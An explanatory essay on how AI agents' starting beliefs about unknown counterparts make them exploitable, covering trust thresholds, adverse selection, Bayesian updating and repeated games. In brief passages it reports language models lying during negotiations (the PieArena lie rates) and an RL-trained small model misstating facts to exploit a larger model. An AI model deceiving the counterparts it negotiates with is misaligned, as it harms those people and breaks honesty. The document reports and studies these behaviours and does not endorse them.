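# What AI agents assume about unknown counterparts, and how it makes them exploitable

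## What are baseline assumptions about other agents, and when is an agent exploitable?

Baseline assumptions are what an agent takes to be true of another agent's unknown properties before it has any evidence about that agent in particular. An agent is any person, firm or program that chooses among actions, and its counterpart is the agent it is dealing with. Game theorists have studied baseline assumptions formally since 1967. These assumptions now matter in practice for artificial intelligence because software deals with strangers on its owners' behalf. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei et al., 2025) cites an early example, OpenAI's Operator, which could use a web browser to compare products and buy them.

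Suppose a purchasing agent is trying to buy a used camera lens from a seller who also has an agent. A working lens is worth 100 to the buyer and 60 to the seller; a broken one is worth nothing to either. The purchasing agent can see the listing, the price and the seller's messages. It cannot see the lowest price the seller would accept, whether the description is true, or how well the seller's agent reasons. It also cannot tell whether that agent learns from the buyers it meets, or whether it runs on the same underlying model as the purchasing agent and may therefore reason in the same way. Chan and colleagues argue that attributing an agent's actions to a particular human or legal entity can help to establish trust. Without that attribution, the purchasing agent has to make assumptions about what it cannot see.

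How well a counterpart bargains is an unreliable guide to its honesty or its reasoning. *PieArena* (2026), which set language models to negotiate with one another, found that xAI's Grok 4 negotiated competitively while lying comparatively little, and that several models with middling results were very poor at arithmetic. Lie rates ranged from about 11% for Grok 4 to about 40% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at 34% and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 32%. Language models judged what counted as a lie, though the researchers checked those judgements against human annotations. Newer models have since succeeded all four.

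### Payoffs, strategies and equilibrium

In game theory, a game consists of players, the actions open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. The payoff is a number that represents everything the player cares about in the outcome, so it need not be money. A strategy is a complete rule for choosing actions, and it may involve chance. A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest payoff against the other players' strategies. In a Nash equilibrium, every player's strategy is a best response to the others'.

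The Encyclopedia.com entry *Game Theory* informally describes equilibrium as two conditions: each player acts optimally given its beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct. If play departs from equilibrium, at least one player either held a false belief or chose badly given its beliefs. Only the false belief can be a faulty baseline assumption, although both errors may produce losses that look the same to an observer.

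In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. The usual small example is matching pennies, in which two players each show heads or tails, and one wins a penny if the coins match and loses a penny if they do not. Most dealings are mixed-motive, meaning the players' interests partly coincide and partly conflict. The buyer and seller of the lens both profit from any price between 60 and 100, but they want different prices within that range.

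The best-known mixed-motive game is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 3 each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting gives a player more whatever the other does (5 against 3, or 1 against 0), so mutual defection is the only equilibrium, even though both players would prefer mutual cooperation. In a single round, therefore, no belief about the counterpart's action makes cooperation the better choice. An agent that cooperates anyway has made a mistake, values something the payoffs leave out, or thinks its choice is linked to the other player's.

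### Harsanyi's types

A best response is easy to define when the other side's strategy is known. With a stranger, trying to work one out leads to an infinite regress, which Harsanyi (1967) described in detail in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*. Player 1's choice depends on what player 1 expects player 2's payoffs to be, on what player 1 thinks player 2 expects player 1's payoffs to be, and so on, through further beliefs about each other's beliefs.

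Harsanyi avoided the regress by summarizing everything a player privately knows in a single description, the player's type. In his model, chance draws a type for each player before the game begins, from a joint probability distribution that all the players know, and each player then sees only its own type. This turns a game with unknown rules into one with known rules and a hidden first move, which ordinary game theory can analyze.

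Harsanyi's example is two firms that compete on price without knowing each other's costs. For each firm, one chance event before the competition sets its costs and financial resources, and another sets how much it knows about its rival. A type therefore includes a player's information and beliefs as well as its preferences. In Harsanyi's second interpretation of the same mathematics, chance draws the players themselves from populations of mixed types. This interpretation suits the lens market, where the purchasing agent meets one of many sellers' agents.

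The probabilities that an agent gives to the possible types before it observes the counterpart are its prior; those it gives afterwards are its posterior. If *p(t)* is the probability of type *t*, the agent picks the strategy *s* with the highest expected payoff:

expected payoff of *s* = sum over all types *t* of *p(t)* × (payoff of *s* against type *t*)

In these terms, a baseline assumption is the prior, or the part of it that concerns a single property such as honesty. A type can be a pattern of behavior with no preferences behind it. *Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs* (2024), for example, treats each mixture of heads and tails that an opponent might play in matching pennies as a separate type. This is convenient for describing software, which may simply follow a rule.

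For most of the work, Harsanyi made the idealising assumption that all the players' beliefs derive from the same distribution. That distribution also governs the draw in the equivalent game, so no player starts out with the wrong odds. An AI agent that learned its habits among one population of counterparts and now works among another may start out with the wrong odds. Harsanyi also analysed how to exploit an opponent's mistaken beliefs in the sequel, *Games with Incomplete Information Played by “Bayesian” Players Part II* (1968).

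Harsanyi also defined a player's subjective probabilities in terms of the player's choices. On this view, a language model can have a baseline assumption about strangers' honesty without ever stating a probability, if its choices are coherent enough to imply one. But this assumption is difficult to infer from the model's choices, because they reflect its preferences as well as its beliefs.

### Beliefs, skills and preferences

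A purchasing agent might pay 80 for a broken lens for several reasons. It may have assumed before the conversation began that nearly all sellers are honest, which is a baseline assumption. It may have started with reasonable doubts but missed the evasions in the seller's answers, which is a failure of skill in reading others. It may have noticed the evasions but kept its initial estimate of the seller's honesty, which is a failure to update on evidence. Or it may have foreseen the risk and paid anyway because it cared about the seller's income. That generosity is a preference, so correcting the agent's beliefs would not change it.

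*Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, by Cecilia Tilli of the Cooperative AI Foundation, lists properties of agents that might predict how their interactions turn out. The entry for baseline assumptions reads: "What assumptions does the agent make about unknown properties of other agents?" Theory of mind, the ability to model what others want and how they decide, has a separate entry, as does skill at assessing trustworthiness. Altruism is in a different cluster, among motivations. Updating on evidence has no entry. Of these four properties, it is probably the hardest to tell apart from a baseline assumption in practice, because an agent that never updates will keep acting on its prior indefinitely.

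### Exploitability in zero-sum games

For two-player zero-sum games there is an exact definition. Every finite game of this kind has a value, *v*, which is the average payoff that one player can guarantee itself and that the other player can hold it down to. The exploitability of a strategy *s* is the value minus what *s* earns against its worst possible opponent:

exploitability of *s* = *v* − (lowest expected payoff of *s* against any opposing strategy)

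*Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (2022) defines exploitability this way. *Complexity and Algorithms for Exploiting Quantal Opponents in Large Two-Player Games* (2020) measures it from the opponent's side, as the amount a fully rational opponent can win above the value of the game. The two amounts are equal in a zero-sum game.

Matching pennies has a value of 0. An agent that shows heads with probability *p* earns −|2*p* − 1| at worst, so its exploitability is |2*p* − 1|. That is 0 for a fair coin flip, 0.2 for 60% heads, and 1 for heads every time. Suppose the player who wins on a match believes the opponent slightly favours heads. The best response to that belief is always to show heads, which has the maximum exploitability of 1. Exploitability is a property of the strategy, so even if the belief is correct, an opponent that is free to change its play can exploit the agent.

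An agent's actual losses can badly understate how exploitable it is. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) trained an agent with a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm on Leduc poker, a miniature form of the game. It lost an average of 0.72 points a game against a near-equilibrium opponent. Against an opponent computed specifically to beat it, its average loss over the two seats was 2.39, slightly more than for an agent that plays at random. But exploitability doesn't measure skill, because, as the paper points out, a strong chess program with one fatal line of play and a program that always resigns are both maximally exploitable. The paper suggests also looking at how much training an opponent needs to find the weakness.

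### Exploitability when interests overlap

None of this carries over neatly to mixed-motive games. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) uses a common general formula that averages how much each player could gain by switching to a best response. The result is zero exactly when the players are in equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, this distance from equilibrium is a poor measure of harm. Two cooperators who earn 3 each score 2, because either could gain 2 by defecting, while two defectors who earn 1 each score 0, the best possible score.

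There is also no single value to subtract from, because different equilibria can give a player different payoffs. If two friends want to go to the cinema together but prefer different films, one equilibrium favours the first friend, another favours the second, and a third, in which both choose at random, is worse for both. *Complexity and Algorithms for Exploiting Quantal Opponents in Large Two-Player Games* therefore reports only expected payoffs, not exploitability, outside zero-sum games. No accepted measure has replaced exploitability there, so any claim that an agent is exploitable in a mixed-motive setting has to name its benchmark. Two benchmarks are useful.

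One benchmark is the security value, the highest expected payoff that an agent can guarantee itself whatever the counterpart does. In the prisoner's dilemma it is 1, which an agent secures by defecting. An agent that cooperates with a defector gets 0, which is 1 less than its security value. For the lens buyer the security value is 0, since the buyer can always decline to deal. Tennenholtz (2002), in *Competitive Safety Analysis*, found strategies that secure this amount appealing, especially when it is close to the equilibrium payoff, because they do not rely on others behaving as predicted.

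The other benchmark is the payoff the agent would have received with accurate beliefs about the counterpart. The two benchmarks can give different results, as three outcomes of the lens deal show.

| What happens | Buyer's payoff | Shortfall from security value | Shortfall from payoff with accurate beliefs | Effect on seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer pays 95 for a sound lens that the seller would have sold for 60 | 5 | none | 35 | gains 35 |
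| Buyer pays 80 for a broken lens | −80 | 80 | 80 | gains 80 |
| Buyer suspects fraud and refuses a sound lens at a firm price of 80 | 0 | none | 20 | loses 20 |

The buyer who pays 95 still gets at least their security value, even though a false belief about the seller's lowest price has moved 35 from the buyer to the seller. The suspicious buyer also loses through a false belief, but the seller loses too. That loss comes from error and isn't exploitation, because exploitation requires the counterpart to profit.

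An agent can also lose through bad luck. A buyer may know that one seller in twenty cheats, pay 80 for a lens with an expected gain of 15, and receive a broken one. The buyer had the odds right, and the purchase was sensible. For baseline assumptions, "accurate beliefs" therefore has to mean accurate odds for the population, since nobody can know a particular stranger in advance. But if cheats learn that this buyer never asks for a test photograph and start to seek it out, its losses will rise above what one cheat in twenty would cause, and the excess is exploitation.

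Researchers can also test whether an agent is exploitable by training an opponent against it. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) does this in Trust-and-Split, a bargaining game with conversation. A small model, Qwen-2.5-7B, was trained by reinforcement learning to maximise its own reward against a frozen copy of GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open-weight model from OpenAI, running at low reasoning effort. The small model did poorly at first, but after roughly 50 training steps its reward was climbing while the larger model's fell. It sometimes misstated which player held the dominant hand while making a proposal in its own favour. The same kind of learner ended up cooperating when it played against agents that cooperate with cooperators and retaliate against defectors. The experiment shows that the larger model was exploitable, but not why. GPT-OSS-120B may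 have assumed that strangers tell the truth, or it may have had no settled view and failed to check.

### Where the hypothesis comes from

The proposal that baseline assumptions affect exploitability comes from the same list by Tilli, who writes that exploitability "may be heavily influenced by" the baseline assumptions an agent makes. The list grew out of a workshop at the Cooperative AI Summer Retreat in 2025. Tilli doubts that classic games played by current language models can predict real conduct, and wants researchers to study properties one at a time to find out how each affects outcomes. Exploitability is one of those properties, and covers how easily others can exploit the agent and whether the agent protects itself or punishes exploiters. Tilli mentions its link to baseline assumptions as one of several examples of how the properties overlap, and doesn't support it with a model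 or experiment.

Tilli presented a later version, *Agent Properties for Multi-Agent Safety*, at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026. This version also distinguishes properties observable in a single agent from those that appear only in relation to other agents. Exploitability seems to be the second kind, since it shows only when another agent takes advantage of it, whereas a baseline assumption might be detectable in one agent alone. If so, a simple test of the assumption could warn of losses that would otherwise be discovered only when the agent met an exploiter. The foundation's funding page, *The Science of Agent Networks*, still lists the link between individual properties and wider outcomes as research it would like to fund.

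Tilli's "may" is appropriate because a mistaken prior doesn't harm an agent until the agent acts on it. A counterpart can benefit only if it can anticipate that action and has a profitable response.

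## How does a wrong starting belief become another agent's gain?

The simplest choice an agent can base on its belief about a stranger is whether to deal or stay out. Suppose the agent gains *g* if it deals with an honest counterpart, loses *l* if it deals with one that cheats, and gets 0 if it stays out. The two meet only once, so the agent has no later round in which to learn or retaliate.

### The trust threshold

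If the agent gives probability *p* to the counterpart's being honest, its expected payoff from dealing is:

*p* × *g* − (1 − *p*) × *l* = (*g* + *l*) × (*p* − *l*/(*g* + *l*))

Dealing is better on average than staying out only when *p*, the probability of honesty, is above *l*/(*g* + *l*). This fraction is the trust threshold. With *g* = 4 and *l* = 6, it is 0.6. The buyer who can pay 80 for the camera lens would gain 20 if it is sound and lose 80 if it is broken, so the buyer's threshold is 0.8.

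The sociologist James Coleman (1982), in *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems*, treated trust as a bet and reached the same rule, that it is worth placing when the odds of honesty, *p*/(1 − *p*), exceed *l*/*g*. In one of Coleman's cases, a manager at Hambros, a London merchant bank, committed £200,000 over the telephone, with nothing signed, to free a Norwegian shipowner's vessel from an Amsterdam shipyard. The manager knew the possible loss but could only guess at the possible gain, which was future business from the shipowner. If that business had been worth £10,000, the threshold for *p* would have been about 0.95.

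With *g* = 4 and *l* = 6, four different beliefs lead to only two choices:

| Belief that a stranger is honest | Choice | Average payoff where 80% are honest | Average payoff where 30% are honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | deals | +2 | −3 |
| 0.8 | deals | +2 | −3 |
| 0.65 | deals | +2 | −3 |
| 0.5 | stays out | 0 (forgoes 2) | 0 |

An error therefore matters only when the belief and the truth lie on opposite sides of the threshold, so the size of an error is a poor guide to the loss it causes. An agent that believes 0.95 when the truth is 0.65 loses nothing. An agent that believes 0.65 when the truth is 0.55 makes a smaller error, but it deals when it should stay out and loses 0.5 per deal on average. Once an agent has chosen wrongly, its average loss is (*g* + *l*) times the distance between the true share of honest counterparts and the threshold, regardless of what it believed.

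The threshold also depends on what the agent cares about. *On the Reliability of Trusting* (James, 2001) describes a version by Snijders and Keren that replaces money with utility, so that regret at having trusted a cheat counts toward the loss. An agent that feels such regret needs a higher probability of honesty before it will deal, so two agents with the same belief may choose differently.

### Setting a price for an unknown buyer

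An agent has to guess other things besides honesty, such as a buyer's limit, which is the most the buyer would pay. Suppose a seller has no costs and names a single price, which the buyer accepts or refuses. The seller doesn't know the buyer's limit but thinks it is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and *M*. A price of *x* then sells with probability 1 − *x*/*M*, so expected revenue is *x* × (1 − *x*/*M*), which is highest at *x* = *M*/2. The seller therefore asks 50 if it thinks the limit is between 0 and 100, but only 30 if it thinks the limit is between 0 and 60.

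A buyer whose limit is 100 gains 20 from the second seller's error. If limits are spread evenly from 0 to 100, the seller who asks 30 makes a sale 70% of the time and earns an average of 21 per buyer, compared with 25 at a price of 50. Buyers gain more than the seller loses. Their average surplus (the limit minus the price, or zero if they don't buy) rises from 12.5 to 24.5, partly because buyers with limits between 30 and 50 can now buy. Exploiting a false belief can therefore increase the two sides' combined gains, even though the seller earns less.

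Even a small error in the seller's belief changes the price. A seller who thinks the top of the range is 96 asks 48, so each buyer who would have paid 50 saves 2. The seller loses only 0.04 on average and would need a great many sales to notice.

The buyer with a limit of 100 has a reason to encourage the low estimate. *How to manipulate truthful prior-dependent mechanisms?* (2016) models buyers who do this by consistently bidding as if their values came from a different distribution. This can work because sellers often estimate their priors from past bids, as in auctions for search advertisements. Bidding one's true value may be the best policy when the seller's prior is fixed, but may no longer be when the seller uses current bids to set the prior for later auctions.

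### When the average is right but the sample is not

Even an accurate belief can lead to losses when cheats seek out a trusting agent, as in the lens example. In the one-shot deal, a few extra approaches by cheats are enough. Suppose 80 of 100 sellers are honest and the agent believes exactly that. Each honest seller approaches the agent once, but each cheat, having heard that the agent is trusting, approaches it three times. Only 80 of the 140 approaches are then honest, about 57%, which is below the threshold of 0.6. The agent is still right about the population, but it wrongly assumes that 80% of the approaches it receives are honest, so it keeps trusting and its average payoff falls from +2 to about −0.3.

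Economists call it adverse selection when the terms an agent offers attract the counterparts it would least like to meet. The standard account is Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), a "lemon" being a bad used car. In its model, car quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. A car of quality *x* is worth *x* to its owner and 1.5*x* to a buyer, so both sides could profit from the sale of any car, but only the owner knows *x*.

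A buyer who knows that the average quality of all cars is 1 might offer 1.2, expecting a car worth 1.5. Owners of cars with quality above 1.2 keep them, so the cars for sale have an average quality of 0.6 and are worth an average of 0.9 to the buyer. The buyer loses an average of 0.3 on each purchase, while the sellers gain an average of 0.6. A lower offer doesn't help, because at any price *p* up to 2, the average quality for sale is *p*/2, which is worth only three quarters of *p* to the buyer.

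Buyers in Akerlof's own analysis understand this, so they don't buy at any price. Nobody exploits them, but the market disappears. Akerlof puts the loss at half a unit for each car that could have been sold, and argues that the cost of dishonesty includes this lost legitimate business as well as what cheats take from their victims.

In lending, a newcomer's main problem can be ignorance of the borrowers. Akerlof reports that village moneylenders in India charged 15, 25 or even 50%, while large city banks had prime rates of 6 to 10%. A middleman who borrowed in the city to lend in the village was likely to attract the worst borrowers and lose money, because he did not know the villagers as the moneylender did. Cotton-ginning companies in Iran that lent money to growers expected large losses from unpaid debts in their first years because they did not yet know the growers.

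### Checking, and how it changes the number of cheats

So far the agent could only deal or stay out. James objects to this limit in Coleman's model, because in practice an agent that doesn't trust the other side could monitor it, insure itself or go to court. Suppose the agent can pay *c* to check whether a counterpart is honest before deciding. Checking everyone and dealing only with the honest yields *p* × *g* − *c*. This is better than staying out if *p* is above *c*/*g*, and better than dealing unchecked if *p* is below 1 − *c*/*l*.

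With *g* = 4, *l* = 6 and a check that costs 0.6, checking is the best choice for any belief between 0.15 and 0.9. Beliefs of 0.65 and 0.95 led to the same act when the agent could only deal or stay out, but now they lead to different ones. If 65% of counterparts are honest, the agent that believes 0.65 checks and earns 2 on average, while the agent that believes 0.95 deals unchecked and earns 0.5. Whether an overestimate does harm therefore depends on the options available, and the less a check costs, the more an agent loses by being too trusting to use it.

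Güth, Kliemt and Peleg (2000), in *Co-evolution of Preferences and Information in Simple Games of Trust*, derived the same range in different notation. A check rarely finds anyone worth dealing with when few counterparts are trustworthy, and it rarely prevents a loss when nearly all of them are. With the numbers used here, a check that costs more than 2.4 isn't worth making, whatever the agent believes.

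The share of honest counterparts also depends on how much agents check. The economist Robert Frank built a theory of honesty on this interaction, starting with *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* (1987). Blushing may reveal a lie, but a person known to blush has an advantage wherever others need to trust them. Frank asks which tastes would survive if they spread according to how well they solve trust problems like this one.

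*Explaining Tastes*, the instructor's chapter for Frank's textbook treatment, gives an example in which two cooperators who pair up get 6 each and two defectors get 4 each. When a defector pairs with a cooperator, the defector gets 8 and the cooperator gets 0. Cooperators can buy goggles for 1 that show whether another player is a cooperator or a defector.

If fewer than five in six people are cooperators, the goggles are worth buying. Cooperators then find one another and net 5 each, while defectors can pair only with each other and get 4, so the cooperators' share of the population grows. Above five in six, cooperators do better by pairing at random, so they stop buying goggles. Defectors can then meet cooperators, and just above that threshold they average about 7.3 while cooperators average about 5. The defectors' share grows until the goggles are worth buying again. The population therefore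 returns to five cooperators in every six people from either direction.

An agent in this population that believes five in six strangers are honest is exactly right. But the share of honest strangers stays at that level only because cooperators start checking whenever it falls. If all cooperators relied on this belief and never checked, the belief would soon be false.

The share of defectors, one in six, equals the price of the goggles divided by the 6 that a cooperator loses by meeting a defector instead of another cooperator. If the goggles cost 0.5, the share would settle at one in twelve. Frank states in *The Evolution of Defectors and Cooperators* that, in general, the more it costs to detect character, the larger the share of defectors in a society. But this relation would fail if two defectors got 5.5 each instead of 4, because defectors would then outdo cooperators whatever the mix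 of the two, and the cooperators would die out.

A similar balance can arise when the other side chooses whether to cheat. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) describes a game in which Alice can trust Bob's robot, walk away, or pay to simulate it and see what it will do. In one equilibrium, Alice sometimes trusts and sometimes simulates, while Bob sometimes sends a robot that cooperates and sometimes one that defects.

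Suppose that in the lens market an inspection costs the buyer 4, the price is 80, and sellers choose whether to send a sound lens or a broken one. Buyers are indifferent between inspecting and trusting when one seller in twenty cheats, because the expected loss from trusting is then also 4. A seller gains 20 from an honest sale and 80 from an undetected fraud, so sellers are indifferent when buyers inspect three quarters of the time. At these rates, a buyer who never inspects earns 15 on average, the same as one who always does. No single buyer loses by being trusting, but if enough of them stop inspecting, every seller will do better by cheating. A trusting default shared by many purchasing agents could have that effect even if each agent's belief was accurate when its developers tested it.

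The balance need not be stable. In Güth and colleagues' model, players evolve the ability to detect trustworthiness instead of choosing to buy it. The shares of trustworthy people and of people who can detect them then circle around a resting point without settling. When detectors are rare, untrustworthy people do well and multiply. This makes detection worthwhile, so detectors multiply and trustworthy people regain the advantage, until detection is no longer worthwhile. An agent's belief could be accurate at one stage of such a cycle and badly wrong at another.

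Cheats also have to pass as honest. *Strategic dynamics of social mimicry* (2013) models a society in which some people have a desirable characteristic and the rest differ in how hard it is for them to fake it. Those who can fake it most easily have the most reason to try, and more will find it worthwhile as the rewards of acceptance rise. If 60% of people have the characteristic and half of the others successfully imitate it, anyone who takes appearances at face value will be wrong about a quarter of the people who seem to have it.

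Frank's answer to mimicry is that emotions are hard to fake. Collins (2012), in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason*, a review of Frank's later book, doubts this because many psychopaths can appear trustworthy. Collins suggests that cheats may fail to spread because people find them out too often and their reputations suffer, in which case reputation matters more than visible signs of emotion such as blushing. The objection seems stronger for software that communicates in text, where honest and dishonest messages can be equally easy to write. Güth and Kliemt (2004), in *The Evolution of Trust(worthiness) in the Net*, conclude that trustworthiness must be detectable if good conduct is to survive in large online interactions, and see a role for organisations that track participants' conduct.

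Refusing to deal can limit cheating too. In *The emergence of reciprocally beneficial cooperation*, Beraldo and Sugden modify a game like the prisoner's dilemma so that players can decline to take part and the payoff from mutual cooperation varies, sometimes exceeding the payoff from cheating a cooperator. Cooperation can then persist even among anonymous strangers, because the option to stay out keeps cheating less frequent.

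### The conditions for exploitation

A counterpart can exploit an error in an agent's starting belief only if the error changes what the agent does and the counterpart can predict that action and profit from it. The belief must be wrong about the counterparts the agent will actually meet, so an agent can be exploited even when its belief is correct for the whole population.

Many wrong starting beliefs don't affect what an agent does. The agent that believes 0.95 instead of 0.65, for example, makes the same choice if it can only deal or stay out. A seller can also choose a procedure that doesn't use its prior. In a second-price auction without a minimum price, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so the seller's estimate of what buyers will pay has no effect. *Ex-Ante Truthful Distribution-Reporting Mechanisms* (2025) cites a result that, with *n* bidders and under standard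 assumptions, such an auction earns at least (*n* − 1)/*n* of the revenue of the best auction designed with full knowledge of the distribution of buyers' values. The guaranteed share is half with two bidders, nine tenths with ten, and zero with one, so a seller who must name a price to a single stranger still has to guess.

A buyer who happens upon the seller asking 30 gains by luck, but to exploit such errors a buyer must predict them, and can then seek out that seller or encourage the low estimate. Software may be especially easy to predict. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023) notes that anyone who has an agent's source code can run it to see what it will do, though this takes some resources.

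Suppose an agent's trust in strangers swings between 0.3 and 0.9 for reasons no outsider can observe. A cheat can't tell when to approach it, and may not bother if each attempt takes a lot of time or money. But if attempts take very little of either, the cheat can keep trying until one succeeds, or try a thousand agents at once, in which case it only needs to predict that some of them will deal with it.

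Other errors don't benefit the counterpart. If the seller thinks buyers' limits run from 0 to 200 when they stop at 100, it asks 100 and sells almost nothing, so the buyers lose too. Guarantees can also remove the profit from misplaced trust, provided a cheat can't ignore them. Akerlof lists them among the institutions that counteract uncertainty about quality, because they move the risk from buyer to seller. If a guarantee makes the cheat repay 5 of the 6 that the agent loses, the agent's threshold falls from 0.6 to 0.2, and the agent comes out slightly ahead even where only 30% of counterparts are honest.

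When an agent is too suspicious and turns a stranger away, the stranger usually gains nothing, but someone else may. Akerlof observes that where outside investors risk being cheated, firms with a reputation for honest dealing can charge more than competition would allow (a monopoly rent). An agent that underestimates strangers' honesty may pay that premium needlessly, which gives an established firm a reason to keep it suspicious.

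## Does the starting belief still matter after the other agent has been observed?

An error in an agent's prior often stops mattering fairly quickly when the agent deals with the same counterpart many times, because it can revise its belief after every round. But some errors prevent the agent from seeing the evidence that would correct them, and others cause damage that lasts after the belief is corrected.

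### Updating by multiplying odds

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds of "cheat" after an observation = odds before × (probability of the observation from a cheat ÷ its probability from an honest counterpart)

Suppose an honest seller accidentally fails to deliver 5% of the time, and a cheat fails 50% of the time. A failure is ten times as likely from a cheat, so each one multiplies the odds that the seller is a cheat by 10. If we ignore successful deliveries, an agent that starts with odds of 1 to 99 needs two failures before it considers the seller more likely a cheat than honest, and an agent that starts with 1 to 9,999 needs four.

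Each success counts in the seller's favour, multiplying the odds of "cheat" by 0.5/0.95, or about 0.53. If a cheat alternates between failing and delivering, the two agents need three and six failures, respectively, before they consider the seller more likely than not to be a cheat.

The odds at which an agent should stop dealing depend on the payoffs and needn't be even. Suppose the agent gains 4 from a delivery and loses 6 from a failure. On average, it then gains 3.5 a round with an honest seller and loses 1 with a cheat. If it considers only the next round, it should continue until the odds that the seller is a cheat exceed 3.5 to 1. If we again ignore successes, the first agent stops after the third failure and the second after the fifth.

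A stronger prior that the other agent is honest therefore gives a cheat more rounds to exploit before it is identified, but not many more. Making the prior odds of honesty a hundred times higher adds only two failures to the number needed to identify the cheat, because that number grows with the logarithm of the odds. The extra loss is small for an agent that can walk away from a known cheat. The total can still be large if the cheat can repeat this with other agents, or with the same agent under a new name.

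### When predictions become accurate

In *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, Kalai and Lehrer (1993) studied players who repeat a game forever, each starting with its own beliefs about the others' strategies. They proved that if those beliefs are compatible with the strategies the players really use, Bayesian updating eventually gives each player accurate predictions of future play, and play approaches a Nash equilibrium. Compatible beliefs can be badly wrong, as long as they give some positive probability to everything that has a positive probability of happening.

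If a prior gives a type probability zero, no evidence can raise that probability, because zero multiplied by anything is still zero. An agent that is certain no seller cheats will attribute twenty failures in a row to bad luck. The result also concerns the long run and doesn't limit how much a player loses before then. A purchasing agent could lose its whole budget in the third round, long before its predictions become accurate.

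Accurate predictions don't always reveal the counterpart's type either. Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours*, describe a counterpart that could be one of two types. Both types cooperate as long as the agent cooperated in the previous round. If the agent defects, one type starts defecting forever with a probability of 0.1, and the other with a probability of 0.5. An agent that always cooperates will predict this counterpart perfectly without learning which type it is. The difference would matter only if the agent defected, perhaps by mistake.

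The usual formula also assumes that the counterpart's type stays the same. In another of Albrecht and colleagues' examples, one type always takes action A, the other always takes B, and the counterpart switches between them at random. Once the agent has seen both actions, it has ruled out both types, and the formula no longer gives an answer. Adding the probabilities of the observed actions instead of multiplying them solves this problem, but against a counterpart that always takes action A, an agent using the additive rule can end up giving a probability of one third to a type that chooses between A and B at random.

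Kalai and Lehrer's condition can be hard to meet when every player is learning. Albrecht and colleagues cite work by Nachbar and by Foster and Young on games in which players can't predict correctly while also playing optimally given their beliefs about each other's behaviour.

### Early moves that outlast the error

An agent's prior can affect its payoffs long after it has learned its counterpart's type, even if it learned the type quickly. Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015) tested this in *An Empirical Study on the Practical Impact of Prior Beliefs over Policy Types*, using an algorithm that keeps a list of possible types, updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule and plans a fixed number of moves ahead. It played 78 repeated games in which each player has two actions and ranks the four outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). The two players have the same favourite outcome in 21 of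 the games and different favourites in the other 57.

In every match, the algorithm had a list of ten types that included the true one. The researchers generated the lists in three ways. The first method produced types that aim for a particular pattern of joint play and differ in how they react when the other player departs from it. The other two used simulated evolution to produce decision trees and small neural networks, respectively.

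There were also three kinds of opponent. The first was a randomly generated type, which played for 100 rounds. The second was a "fictitious player", which assumes the other side will keep choosing each action as often as it has so far. The third was a fictitious player that also considers what both sides did in the previous round. The two fictitious players played for 10,000 rounds, in the 48 games where they had no action that was best regardless of what the algorithm did.

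The researchers compared ten ways of setting the prior:

- A uniform prior gave all ten types the same probability.
- A random prior gave almost no probability to half of the types, chosen at random.
- Four "value" priors favoured types according to how well play against them could go. The measure was the algorithm's own payoff, the opponent's payoff, the sum of the two or their product.
- Four more priors used the same measures but were the output of an optimisation that tried to minimise the expected loss from planning against the wrong type.

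The algorithm often identified the opponent's true type within 3 to 5 rounds, and in most cases within 20. Its long-run payoffs still depended on the prior, with all three sets of types and against all three kinds of opponent. Albrecht and colleagues explain that different priors can lead to different opening moves, which change the opponent's behavior and, in turn, the algorithm's later moves.

For example, one of the generated types, the trigger type, could cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma until the agent defects and then defect forever. As before, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Suppose the agent knows that its counterpart is either this type or one that always defects. The counterpart's first move will reveal which it is, whatever the agent does.

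If the counterpart is the trigger type, an agent that opens by cooperating can earn 3 every round, while an agent that opens by defecting earns 5 once and then 1 a round. After 100 rounds, the first agent has 300 and the suspicious one has 104, even though both knew the counterpart's type after the first round. The suspicious agent hasn't been exploited, because its counterpart also does worse, with 99 instead of 300.

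### Planning further ahead

Albrecht and colleagues found that looking further ahead could either shrink or enlarge the effect of the prior. With a long enough horizon, the algorithm can detect that its early moves were poor and steer play towards something better. But extending the horizon by less than this can increase the prior's effect. Suppose two types differ only in how they will act several rounds from now. An agent whose horizon ends before those rounds opens in the same way whatever its prior. If its horizon is extended to include them, its prior starts to affect its opening move.

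The prisoner's dilemma example shows a similar rise and fall, though for a slightly different reason: a trigger type never cooperates again once the agent has defected. An agent that plans over *n* rounds, including the current one, gains 2*n* − 2 by opening with cooperation if the counterpart is the trigger type, and loses 1 if the counterpart always defects. It should therefore cooperate if it thinks the probability of a trigger type is above 1/(2*n* − 1).

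- With *n* = 1 the agent always defects, so its prior makes no difference.
- With *n* = 2 the threshold is one third, so an agent that believes 0.2 and an agent that believes 0.5 open differently and may never end up in the same place.
- With *n* = 100 the threshold is about 0.5%, and nearly every prior leads to cooperation.

Long horizons require a lot of computation, however. If each side has two actions, each round has four possible outcomes, so ten rounds have about a million possible sequences.

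### What optimistic priors did

The algorithm got consistently higher payoffs with the prior that favoured types it could do well against than with the uniform prior. The random prior made no consistent difference, so the benefit didn't come merely from concentrating on fewer types. Albrecht and colleagues suggest that an optimistic agent opens with moves suited to a favourable counterpart, and if the counterpart turns out not to be favourable, the agent soon finds out and adjusts.

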